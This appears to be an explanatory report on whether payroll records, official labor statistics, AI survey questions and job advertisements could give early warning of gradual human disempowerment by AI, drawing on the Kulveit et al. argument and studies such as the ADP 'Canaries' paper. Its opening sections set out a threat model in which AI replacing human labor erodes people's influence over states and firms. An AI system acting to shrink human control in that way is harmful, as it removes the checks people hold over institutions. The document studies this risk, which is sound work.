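# Real-Time Economic Indicators as Early Warning of Human Disempowerment by AI

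## What disempowerment would mean, and what an early warning must do

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people step by step. AI safety researchers developed the idea in a January 2025 paper, when most discussion of extreme AI risk concerned deliberate misuse or an abrupt seizure of power by machines. If they are right, the first signs should appear in who gets hired, what companies pay for and where governments get their revenue. Governments already measure much of this, but they designed their statistics for other purposes, and the most complete counts come out months late. An early warning indicator would have to change before the harm is widespread, and early enough for a response. Candidates include payroll records, job advertisements, AI companies' usage logs, business payments and tax receipts.

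### The argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments, markets and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, though nothing guarantees it. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. They also do it without intending to, because the systems depend on them. A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and a company needs them to do the work and buy the product, so neither can neglect people for long without damaging itself. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unintended pressure matters more than elections do, and that it is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

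Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into work that the machines could not do. AI may come to compete across nearly all cognitive work, including the work people would otherwise move into. Firms that hold back from using AI risk losing to firms that do not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. As AI supplies the labor, institutions need people less and have less reason to look after them. The paper compares this to rentier states, which live largely on oil or other outside revenue. Their governments collect little tax from citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits might end up in a similar position. Soldiers and police also limit a government's power because they can refuse orders, and a government that automates their work removes that limit.

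These systems also affect one another. For example, a company can spend its growing profits on lobbying for rules that raise them further. Attempts to fix the problem can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can afford food, but they rely on the state even though it no longer needs them. The paper concludes that if the economy, culture and the state all move in this direction, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes.

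That end state has a mild and a severe form. In the mild form, relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, and may grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks. In the severe form, absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy on paper. The mild form is harder to detect in statistics because output and household income could look healthy throughout. The paper also sketches a simple model in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. If that is even roughly right, rising wages are not evidence of safety, and a warning based on falling wages would come late.

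Economists can test one link in this chain reasonably well, which is whether employers and governments are coming to rely less on human labor. They can track jobs, wages, taxes on wages, and the labor share, which is the part of national income or output that goes to workers as wages and benefits. The next link is the political claim that institutions that need people less will serve them less. Payroll data can't settle that claim, and the evidence for it is historical and open to dispute. Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil, although it also kept taxing its citizens. Retired people are a harder case for the theory, because they supply little labor but still hold a great deal of political power in most rich democracies. A defender of the theory can answer that pensioners live among a working majority whom the state does need, and that nobody knows how they would fare without that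 majority.

So someone could accept every economic figure that supports the argument and still reject its conclusion. Kulveit and colleagues would like more direct measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, but they concede that many of these systems have no outside reference point to measure against.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

Public debate tends to confuse four statements about AI. For a claims clerk at an insurance company, they would be that AI could do one of the clerk's tasks, that somebody uses AI for it, that the clerk's job has gone, and that people have lost influence.

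The clerk spends most of the day reading documents and writing letters, so the occupation will score high on exposure, an estimate of how far AI could do an occupation's tasks. The score would be the same if the insurer had never bought any AI. Observed exposure also uses records of what people use AI for, so it better reflects what happens in the office. Even so, the recorded use may be automation, where AI does a task in a person's place, or augmentation, where it helps a person do the task. The insurer might automate small claims by letting an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps and takes actions on its own, settle them unattended. If the clerk had a chatbot tidy up letters, that would be augmentation. AI companies count and bill use in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or part of one, and a large token bill could come from either kind of use.

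Heavy use of AI does not determine whether the clerk keeps the job. In its Annual Business Survey, the Census Bureau (2025) found that adopting new technology, including AI, had not changed overall worker numbers at the businesses surveyed. The answers describe 2022, so they are nearly useless as a guide to today's AI agents, but they show that adoption can happen without job loss. A firm may want more output from the same staff. It may also cut jobs without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who quit.

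The clerk might lose influence but keep the title and salary, spending the day approving whatever the system recommends. A count of employed people would not change. A recession can put thousands of clerks out of work, but their bargaining power returns when employers want them back two years later. People would probably lose both work and influence if the losses were general and permanent. Before that point, they could lose much more of one than of the other.

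### How official labor statistics come about

The reporting lag, the time between an event and its appearance in published data, varies a good deal across official US statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes its jobs report monthly, usually on the first Friday, from two surveys. For the household survey, Census Bureau interviewers ask about 60,000 homes who is working and who is looking for work, and the unemployment rate is calculated from their answers. For the employer survey, the BLS asks businesses and government bodies how many people they have on the payroll. *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers* (Baker, 2026) gives the number surveyed as almost 120,000.

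The report comes out about three weeks after the period each survey covers. In *Federal Statistics* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, all 14 experts and data users interviewed agreed that the report was timely enough for economic policy and business decisions. Some added that monthly figures can be too infrequent in a sudden shock. The business closures of March 2020 did not show up fully until the report released in May.

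The price of speed is revision. In 2024 about 60% of the employers in the sample had answered in time for the first estimate, and about 90% by the third, two months later. The job growth of July 2023, which GAO uses as its example, went through five published values:

| Published | Estimated job growth in July 2023 | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 187,000 | first estimate |
| September 2023 | 157,000 | more employers had answered |
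| October 2023 | 236,000 | more employers had answered |
| February 2024 | 184,000 | yearly correction to payroll-tax records |
| February 2025 | 148,000 | next yearly correction |

Nobody had blundered. The survey estimate has a margin of error of about 130,000 jobs, and all five values fit comfortably inside it.

The yearly corrections use a third source, the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles it mainly from state unemployment insurance records, in which employers report their workers and wages. It covers about 97% of jobs, compared with 26% for the employer survey, but it comes out much later. The BLS promises each quarter's data within six months of the quarter's end, and the count for June 2026 appeared on December 2 (Newsroom America, *Santa Clara, CA, Posts Largest County Wage Gain at 19.8%*, 2026). In *The Preliminary Benchmark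 Revision Estimate*, Berger (2026) noted in late August that the survey figures ran through July 2026 while the census still stopped at December 2025. The BLS will not correct its monthly series to the March 2026 count until February 2027.

Corrections can be large. Baker lists downward revisions of 598,000 jobs for the year to March 2024 and 898,000 for the year to March 2025, then a preliminary figure of only 79,000 for the year to March 2026. The errors arise partly because closed firms do not answer surveys and new firms are not yet in the sample. The BLS accounts for these firms with a model based on past openings and closures. The model improves the estimates in stable times but can go wrong when conditions change suddenly, as in the recession of 2007 to 2009. It would probably also lag if AI changed how many firms open or how many people new firms hire.

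Small samples are a bigger obstacle to detecting AI's effect on jobs than late data. Each respondent to the household survey represents about 3,500 people, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) report to Congress on plans to modernize the survey. A tenth of a percentage point of unemployment is about 170,000 people, so fewer than 50 changed answers can move the headline rate by that much. If AI put 100,000 people out of work in one month, in a handful of office occupations, the household survey would include about 29 of them, and the loss would be within the employer survey's margin of error. After a year at that rate, 1.2 million jobs would be gone. That loss would be easy to see, but the surveys would still not show its cause.

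The latest jobs report, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), released on December 4, is typical of the data a reader has to work with. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November while unemployment edged down from 4.1% to 4.0%, and the BLS cut its estimate of September's job growth from 60,000 to 3,000. Economists found the combination confusing, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026). The household figures partly explain it. The number of unemployed people fell by 200,000, but the number with jobs rose by only 22,000. On balance, the other 178,000 left the labor force, meaning they were neither working nor looking for work. Over the year, unemployment fell from 4.5% to 4.0% while the share of adults with a job slipped from 59.6% to 59.3%.

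The unemployment rate falls when unemployed people stop looking for work, because they are no longer counted as unemployed. If AI pushed people out of work permanently, part of the damage would therefore look like an improvement. An aging population produces the same pattern, and the headline figures do not distinguish the two causes.

### What federal surveys ask about AI

The main official source on business use of AI is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. It samples about 1.2 million businesses in six panels, according to a description hosted by the National Academies. Its core questions are whether the business used AI in the past two weeks and whether it expects to in the next six months. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of businesses were using AI from December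 2025 to May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to be within six months.

These figures depend heavily on wording. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", so an owner who used a chatbot for emails could truthfully answer no. It now asks about "any business function", so a trend that spans the change mixes the effect of the new wording with any change in behavior. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes most of the gap between an earlier reading of 5% to 7% for firms and the much higher rates workers reported for themselves to measurement. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared the Census figures with a quarterly survey of individuals and a one-time survey of executives, and those adoption rates also differ.

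In 2025, the Census Bureau added questions that address jobs more directly, including whether AI is increasing or decreasing a business's overall employment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* points out that the bureau can link the answers to the same businesses' employment records. In September 2026, the bureau was seeking comment on further questions about AI's economic effects, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026).

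The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI’s Workforce Impacts* proposes that the household survey ask people each month whether they use generative AI for work, how often, and whether their employer provided it. The answers would be recorded alongside each person's job, hours and pay, so researchers could check directly whether the people losing work are those who use AI or those who don't. None of the existing or proposed questions is about who makes the decisions inside a business.

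### Strains on the Bureau of Labor Statistics

GAO found that response rates fell between 2015 and 2025 from 87% to 69% for the household survey and from 62% to 42% for the employer survey. In April 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) loosened its precision target, raising the smallest monthly change in the unemployment rate that must be distinguishable from chance from 0.2 points to 0.3. The household sample is the same size as in 1981, though the population is 61% larger. The BLS told Congress that statisticians now need two months to confirm a 0.18-point change that they could have confirmed in one month twenty years ago.

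An online questionnaire might help. The agency wants to run it alongside the existing survey for about 18 months before relying on it, because people may answer differently online than they would to an interviewer. It estimates that the plan would cost about $60 million a year. The agency sees a chance to "lead the way" in measuring AI's effect on the workforce through a larger redesign, but that would come later, so official help with the question is years away.

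Politics has added to the strain. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, after a weak jobs report with large downward revisions, and accused her without evidence of manipulating it. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reported for Reuters that there has been no evidence of data manipulation and that the agency continued to publish job losses. The White House withdrew Trump's first nominee to succeed her, E.J. Antoni, after some Republicans opposed him. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist at the agency, by 51 to 47 in August 2026. That morning the BLS had released its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal.

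The agency's less visible losses may matter more. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. The government abolished three committees of outside experts and data users in 2025, and GAO found no plan to replace their advice. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) reports that the agency's budget has shrunk for years in real terms, and that it canceled products and samples in 2025 for lack of staff and money.

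A 43-day government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 stopped the household interviews, so October 2025 became the first month in the agency's history without an unemployment rate. Private data could have covered some of that gap, which is a reason to use it besides speed.

### What a faster signal has to get right

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, announcing a set of AI dashboards at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), warned that the world is "flying blind" and cannot rely on lagging indicators. This is only partly fair, because the jobs report is quick. But it lacks fine detail by occupation and any indication of cause, and a replacement that came out a few weeks sooner without supplying those would be of little use.

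Lag still matters because it shortens lead time, the time between a signal and the harm it warns of. If a series turns twelve months before the harm but is published six months late, six months remain, and a legislature can take that long to hold hearings. If revisions often reverse the direction of the first estimate, the lag lasts until the release of an estimate that people can trust.

Fast private data usually cover only part of the population. A payroll company has data only on its clients, and an AI company has data only on its users. Such data can be accurate for millions of people and still be misleading about everyone else.

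Attributing a change to AI is probably the hardest test. Interest rates, immigration and the end of a hiring boom all affect employment, often in the same occupations that AI affects. Researchers usually compare workers in jobs with high and low exposure to AI over the same months. This removes the effect of shocks that hit both groups equally, but not of those that hit only the exposed group, such as higher borrowing costs for software companies.

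A false alarm is a signal that fires when the harm it warns of is not coming. When the harm is rare, a large share of alarms can be false. For example, if serious AI displacement begins in one year out of twenty, an indicator that catches 90% of such years but also fires in 10% of the ordinary ones would give 4.5 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones in a hundred years, so about two alarms in three would be wrong. These rates are invented. Designers can test recession indicators on past recessions, but gradual disempowerment has no past cases, so nobody can say how often a given signal would have caught it.

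An indicator's resistance to manipulation becomes important once decisions depend on it. A trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that starts a policy when an indicator passes a set value. It gives everyone who supplies the figures a motive to distort them. A company might blame AI for layoffs to look modern, or hide AI's part in them to avoid a tax. The McEntarfer affair suggests that governments have motives too, though no one has shown that it changed the figures.

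Finally, it matters whether a signal concerns jobs or power. Most of the available data concern jobs, and could barely change during relative disempowerment if people kept their incomes but stopped deciding anything. A measure of who approves purchases or sets prices might move years earlier, while employment was unchanged, but it would be hard to interpret. Kulveit and colleagues list among their open research questions how to tell helpful augmentation from a loss of human influence, and at what level that loss becomes critical. Until someone answers the second question, there is no agreed threshold at which such a measure should count as a warning.

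## Payroll records: employment of young workers in exposed jobs

A payroll company learns of a hire or a departure within weeks, because it has to start or stop paying someone. Its records contain the ages and job titles of millions of people, so they can be used to track small groups that the official monthly surveys cannot measure reliably. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used such records to look for early effects of AI on employment. They first released the study in August 2025 and revised it a year later with data through June 2026. The revision finds that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the same age group's employment in less exposed occupations. It finds no sign of widespread job loss across the economy.

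### The sample and the exposure groups

The records come from ADP, the largest US payroll processor, whose clients employ more than 26 million people. The study uses only firms with payroll data in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that a client that joins or leaves ADP does not look like hiring or firing. It also includes only full-time workers under 70, which leaves between 3.5 and 5 million people a month.

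ADP sorts more than 7,000 standardized job titles into official occupation codes. About 30% of workers have no title on record, and the researchers fill many of these gaps with a code from the same person's earlier or later records. The general pattern is the same without this step, but the size of the fall changes. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment fell 12% between November 2022 and June 2026 with the gaps filled and 8% with them left empty. Filling gaps only from earlier records gives a fall of 7%, so the difference comes from using later ones. Using later records may exaggerate recent losses, because someone hired last month doesn't have any yet. The same distortion would affect less exposed jobs too, so the gap between the groups is probably more reliable than the fall in either.

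The study measures exposure mainly with scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, rate how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to automation by such models. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank occupations by score and divide them into fifths. Hand laborers, housekeeping cleaners and home health aides are in the least exposed fifth, registered nurses in the middle one, and software developers and customer service representatives in the most exposed. Each fifth has about the same number of occupations, but the number of workers varies widely. In the sample behind the study's public dashboard, the least exposed fifth had 6.4% of the jobs in November 2022, while the most exposed fifth, which includes a great deal of ordinary office work, had 38.3%.

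### What the 19% means

A relative gap in employment can widen because one group shrinks, because the other grows, or both. If employment in each group starts at 100, then falls to 92 among exposed young workers and rises to 113.6 among less exposed young workers, the exposed group is 19% below where it would be had it kept pace (92 / 113.6 = 0.81). Employment in the exposed group has fallen by only 8%, and the rest of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed group. The gap would also be 19% if exposed employment stayed at 100 and less exposed employment rose to 123.5.

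Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three fifths it rose by about 10%. The 19% figure is nearly twice the actual fall in exposed jobs because it assumes that those jobs would otherwise have grown as fast as the others. Most of the dispute about the study is over that assumption.

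The number of jobs involved is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the dashboard's sample in November 2022, and about 57% of the age group's jobs were in the two most exposed fifths. An 11% fall in those jobs equals slightly less than 0.5% of all jobs in the sample. Growth in less exposed work offset most of the fall, so total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%. An indicator that combines all ages or all occupations would barely show the change.

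### The other findings

Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% over the period, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth. Experienced workers in exposed jobs did about as well as those in other jobs. Among young workers, the gap between exposed and other jobs has widened steadily, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

Nearly all of the adjustment came through hiring. Firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs, but those already in them left or lost their jobs less often than before, a drop at least as large as in the least exposed jobs. *AI and the Job Market* (Lorica, 2026) describes a similar pattern in Canada, where the chance of finding a job has diverged between exposed and unexposed work while separation rates have stayed similar. A position that never opens produces no layoff notice and often no unemployment claim, so payroll counts can pick up a loss that those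 sources miss.

The losses are in occupations where people use AI mainly for automation, based on usage records for Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Employment is flat or rising, especially among older workers, in occupations where people use it mainly for augmentation. Base pay has changed little, but it excludes bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in the well-paid occupations most exposed to AI.

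The age pattern may exist because AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. Employment of young workers has grown more slowly in occupations that depend on such knowledge, but this relationship is no longer statistically significant after controlling for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. It may therefore only reflect a poor market for graduates.

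### Comparing workers inside the same firm

Young people in exposed jobs might simply work for firms that ran into trouble. To check, the authors compare exposure groups within each firm, separately for each age group. They count a firm's workers in each group every month and fit an equation of this form:

log(expected number of workers) = firm-and-group term + firm-and-month term + group-and-month term

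The firm-and-group term captures a firm's usual staffing. The firm-and-month term absorbs anything that affects the whole firm at once, such as a hiring freeze or a lost contract. The group-and-month term then measures how far employment in exposed jobs has diverged from employment in the least exposed jobs at the same employer.

For workers aged 22 to 25, this gives a relative decline of about 7% in the most exposed fifth and 11% in the next, both well below 19%. For older workers, the estimates are mostly close to zero. The August and November 2025 versions of the paper led with within-firm estimates of 13% and 16%. The authors have since improved how they match occupations to exposure scores and filled in missing codes. When they apply the original sample rules to the new data, the estimate for the most exposed fifth is less than half what they first reported and could be due to chance.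 The estimate for the next fifth holds up.

The revision leads with the simple 19% gap, which the authors prefer because it needs no modeling choices. But this figure doesn't account for what else was happening at the firms, so the three published headline figures, 13%, 16% and 19%, are not comparable. The authors' summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), acknowledges that the sensitivity of the within-firm results "raises legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused.

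### Other possible causes

The authors call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. They do test several rival explanations, mostly by comparing the change in employment in the most and least exposed fifths after allowing for some other feature of the occupations. This table gives the results for workers aged 22 to 25, from firms with records back to 2018:

| Feature allowed for | Relative decline, percentage points | Margin of error (95%) |
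|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | ±8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | ±10 |
| All three together | 8.0 | ±11 |

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher borrowing costs make firms hire less. However, the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI, so higher rates should have hurt the comparison group more. The authors note that the measure of sensitivity is imperfect. It is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected software or consulting firms. Better evidence against interest rates as the explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and started to fall.

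Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, but this doesn't appear to explain most of the gap. In the larger sample that starts in 2021, the decline is 19.3 points overall, 19.0 without computer occupations and 16.6 without technology firms.

Remote work is an alternative explanation that is harder to dismiss. Many exposed jobs can be done from home, and firms may be reluctant to hire beginners who won't work alongside colleagues in person. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the link between AI exposure and junior employment weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran almost the same analysis on the ADP data and found instead that the link with AI became stronger and the link with remote work disappeared. The results may differ partly because Lambert and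 Schindler defined junior workers by the seniority of their role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues defined them by age. The ADP gap also appears among workers who can't easily do their jobs from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists.

Controlling for education halves the estimated decline from 18 points to 9, and the remaining decline is within the margin of error. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, while graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Something other than AI may therefore explain part of the decline, such as weaker demand for recent graduates because the pandemic disrupted their schooling. The authors reply that AI may reduce employment by doing the work that colleges prepare people for, in which case controlling for education would remove part of the effect they want to measure. They treat the two estimates as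 the ends of a range.

Comparing jobs with similar levels of education does not settle whether AI is reducing young people's employment. In occupations where at least 70% of workers have degrees, employment of young people fell whether exposure to AI was high or moderate, which suggests a general problem for graduates. In occupations where at most 30% have degrees, it fell in the most exposed jobs and rose in the least exposed, as one would expect if AI were responsible. AI and a general problem for graduates could both be contributing.

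The timing is also a problem for the AI explanation. Exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic, and by mid-2020 the most exposed fifth had gained about 13 points on the least exposed among young workers. It then lost about 30 points, of which 13 only undid the earlier gain. The paper argues that a simple return to normal would have stopped by November 2022, when the gain had gone. This is a good argument against blaming the whole fall on the end of the pandemic boom. But the decline began more than two years before ChatGPT came out, so something else must have started it and may have continued after November 2022. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* cites a February 2026 update by the same authors in which, with the fullest set of controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024. The lab thinks the earlier declines probably had other causes.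 The 19% gap is measured from November 2022, so it includes them.

The evidence that AI plays some part is mostly indirect. Losses are worst where people use AI for automation and steadily smaller for older workers, a pattern that none of the rival explanations naturally predicts. The decline is also steepest in the states where people use Claude most, at about 19% for young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs, though those states may differ in their industries. AI has probably contributed, but the data do not show how much.

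### Whether the pattern holds outside ADP's clients

The sample of ADP clients has too many large firms, manufacturers and wholesalers, and too few restaurants and shops, to be typical of US employers. Because it includes only firms that survived the whole period, employment in the sample grew by 6.3% while official US payrolls grew by 3.1%.

The paper compares the ADP payroll data with the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, for 2022 to 2024. In the ADP data, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell 13.2 points behind employment in the least exposed fifth. In the survey, the difference was 2.2 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two sources agree closely in professional services, information and finance, where the gaps are 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration,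 where exposed jobs fell 7.4 points behind in the ADP data but pulled 24.5 points ahead in the survey. Part of the disagreement may come from a change in how the Census Bureau adjusts the survey for immigration. Without those adjustments, the overall gap in the survey roughly doubles to 4.7 points, still far below the ADP figure.

If large companies stop hiring beginners and hospitals, schools or new small firms hire them instead, the ADP sample shows the lost jobs but not the new ones, even though the young people are only working for different employers. The national survey gives some reason to think this has happened, but it ends in 2024, and the ADP gap has widened since. Tucker's 2026 Census Bureau working paper, which uses government records instead of ADP data, found less early-career hiring in exposed industries after ChatGPT's release. A research note from the Stanford Digital Economy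 Lab adds that some of those trends may also predate ChatGPT once the figures are adjusted.

### Studies that find little

The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the US labor market as a whole. Its first analysis, with the Brookings Institution, found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed largely steady since ChatGPT's release, according to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*. The share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs had not been growing either. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that a later analysis again found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment. The mix of occupations was changing at about the same pace as when computers and the internet spread, though slightly faster at the start.

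Yale's findings are compatible with the ADP study, though people often cite them against it. A loss of 0.5% of jobs, all in one age group, would barely change the shares that Yale tracks. The ADP study also finds no economy-wide displacement.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, come closer to a direct challenge. Using the government's household survey, they found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Adding graduates who had stopped looking but still wanted a job raised the rate by nearly two percentage points without changing that conclusion. But the unemployment rate counts a graduate who wanted to write software and now works in a café as employed, while in the ADP data the same person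 would be missing from an exposed occupation. The survey's small sample could also hide a moderate effect. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to how easily people in an occupation can work remotely, so remote work remains a possible explanation.

Denmark has better data than the United States for this purpose, since researchers can link a survey of which firms use AI to monthly government records of everyone those firms employ. *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study from Danmarks Nationalbank, the central bank, links these data for about 4,000 firms and 800,000 workers. It compares firms that first adopted AI in 2023 with firms of similar size in the same industry that never did, after removing each firm's earlier trend.

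Over two years, employment at the adopting firms fell about 8% below trend while average wages did not change. The fall was greatest among workers under 30 and among the highly educated, and it came from reduced hiring. This resembles the ADP result, but Bonin and colleagues found no visible effect on total Danish employment and no clear divergence for young people. They think AI is spreading slowly enough, compared with normal job turnover, that people who would have joined the adopting firms find work at others. Someone with data only from the adopting firms would have reported an alarming decline, even though young people in Denmark were still finding jobs.

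Even with Danish data, researchers disagree about what happens inside firms. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours, for workers or workplaces, two years after ChatGPT's launch, and could rule out effects above 2%. According to RFBerlin's summary of their study, early-career jobs have declined in exposed occupations, but firms adopting generative AI are not driving the decline. The null result covers a shorter period than the central bank's data, which run into 2025, and concerns chatbots in exposed occupations. These differences may explain some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

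Results from the other Nordic countries also vary. *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) repeated the main ADP analyses on data for the whole Finnish population and found no systematic displacement. *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Facius and Iacono, 2026) found small declines for young workers in Norway that could be due to chance. Most of the estimated effects became larger when the analysis assumed a false, earlier arrival date for generative AI, which points to an older trend. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) found that the age mix within Swedish employers shifted after generative AI arrived, but total demand for labor did not fall. Hiring rules, the number of young people and the pace of adoption differ between countries, so the Finnish result does not show that the American gap is spurious.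 But the studies from these three countries show that the evidence for a general loss of work is much weaker when the data cover every employer.

### The monthly dashboard as a warning

Since June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP have published the main charts every month on a dashboard. At launch it covered more than 730 occupations and about 25,000 firms, which had employed 4.6 million people in November 2022. Readers can compare exposure groups by age and sex and look up particular occupations. Among young workers, for example, employment has fallen noticeably for software developers and customer service representatives and risen for home health aides. Women make up more of the exposed workforce than men. In the most exposed fifth, employment of young women has fallen by 4.5% a year since ChatGPT's release, compared with 2.5% for young men.

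The dashboard reports more slowly than the official jobs report. It launched with data through April, and the study's August revision contained data through June, so the lag is between six weeks and two months. The dashboard's advantage is its detail by age and occupation.

The payroll data would also have given a false alarm already. Between mid-2020 and November 2022, a dashboard like this one would have shown employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs falling 13 points relative to those in the least exposed. An alert set at a 10-point fall would have gone off before ChatGPT was released, because of the end of the pandemic boom.

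The series may be hard to compare over several years. Each month the dashboard uses only firms with five years of ADP records, so the set of firms keeps changing and past values may change with it. If the lab keeps that rule, November 2022, the baseline for the current comparison, will drop out of the five-year window in late 2027. The lab also plans to expand and reweight the sample, which should make it more representative but could make the gap jump even if employers' behavior has not changed.

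Payroll entries are hard to fake because employees and tax authorities see the same figures. A firm could still make itself look better by changing job titles or moving work to contractors, who would not appear in a sample of full-time employees. A more practical weakness is that the series depends on ADP's willingness to share its data.

How much lead time the signal gives depends on whether older workers are affected after young ones. The lab reports faint signs of the same pattern among workers up to age 34. If the gap spread steadily to older groups and appeared in data on all employers, it would be much stronger evidence of general displacement than a further widening among 22-to-25-year-olds. If it did not spread, the likelier explanation would be a lasting change in how people start their careers.

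People in their first job rarely set prices or approve budgets, so a fall in their employment is almost no evidence of who makes decisions in a firm today. It could matter later, because junior work gives people the experience to do senior work, as Lorica notes. A firm that trains few beginners now may have few people able to check an AI system's judgment in ten years. Payroll records could show part of this by following today's 22-to-25-year-olds into their thirties, but not until about 2035.

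## Job advertisements, résumés and freelance platforms

A firm that needs fewer workers can often avoid dismissals by not replacing everyone who leaves. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims clerks, 20 of them resign or retire each year, and it decides to replace only half of those. It advertises 50% fewer clerk jobs from the first day, but its number of clerks falls by less than 1% in the first month and 10% in the first year. Because new hires are a small share of the workforce, a change in hiring plans should show in job advertisements months before it is noticeable in employment.

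Firms also have reasons to cut hiring before they cut staff. Dismissals are expensive and damage goodwill, whereas a hiring freeze needs no announcement or consultation (Neely, 2026, *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*). A firm may even stop hiring before AI can do the work. Training a beginner is worthwhile only if the job will still exist in a few years, so a manager who expects AI to take it over has little reason to hire one. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, set out a simple model of this behavior, though they can't test it directly. They add that the fall in junior hiring may prove temporary if firms overestimate what AI will soon be able to do. The fall would then be a false alarm, but if managers are right about AI, it would give warning long before AI can do the work.

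### What Anthropic's clients reported

For *Working with AI* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers held 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, according to Neely, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Ten had hired more, mainly to introduce the AI tools.

About a third of the reductions came from leaving posts unfilled after people resigned. Neely writes that most of the rest were at companies that planned to grow without the extra recruits they would once have needed. This second kind of reduction is hard to detect, because a company that grows by 20% with the same 500 people may place as many advertisements as it did last year. The missing jobs appear only when its advertisements are compared with its sales, or with what it would have placed without AI. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板*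 (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, describes six start-ups that estimated they would need four times their current staff without AI, and a count of advertisements would not include those extra people.

All 58 companies are US enterprise customers of Anthropic. The researchers chose them for range, from AI start-ups to law firms and trucking companies, not to represent American business (Faisal, 2026, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*). The two-thirds figure therefore can't be generalized to the whole economy. Companies that found Claude useless are probably missing, and a manager who cut hiring because of weak sales might prefer to attribute the cut to AI. The interviews were anonymous, which reduces the motive to impress investors.

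Job advertisements can also fall before AI raises productivity, because companies base hiring plans on the gains they expect. Huxiu reports that one company introduced an AI agent to check documents and planned to cut the next year's recruitment of reviewers by more than 90%. Managers then struggled to persuade the existing reviewers to take on twice the work. Some reviewers finished a document in two minutes, while others needed more than ten, and the managers considered offering gift cards as an incentive.

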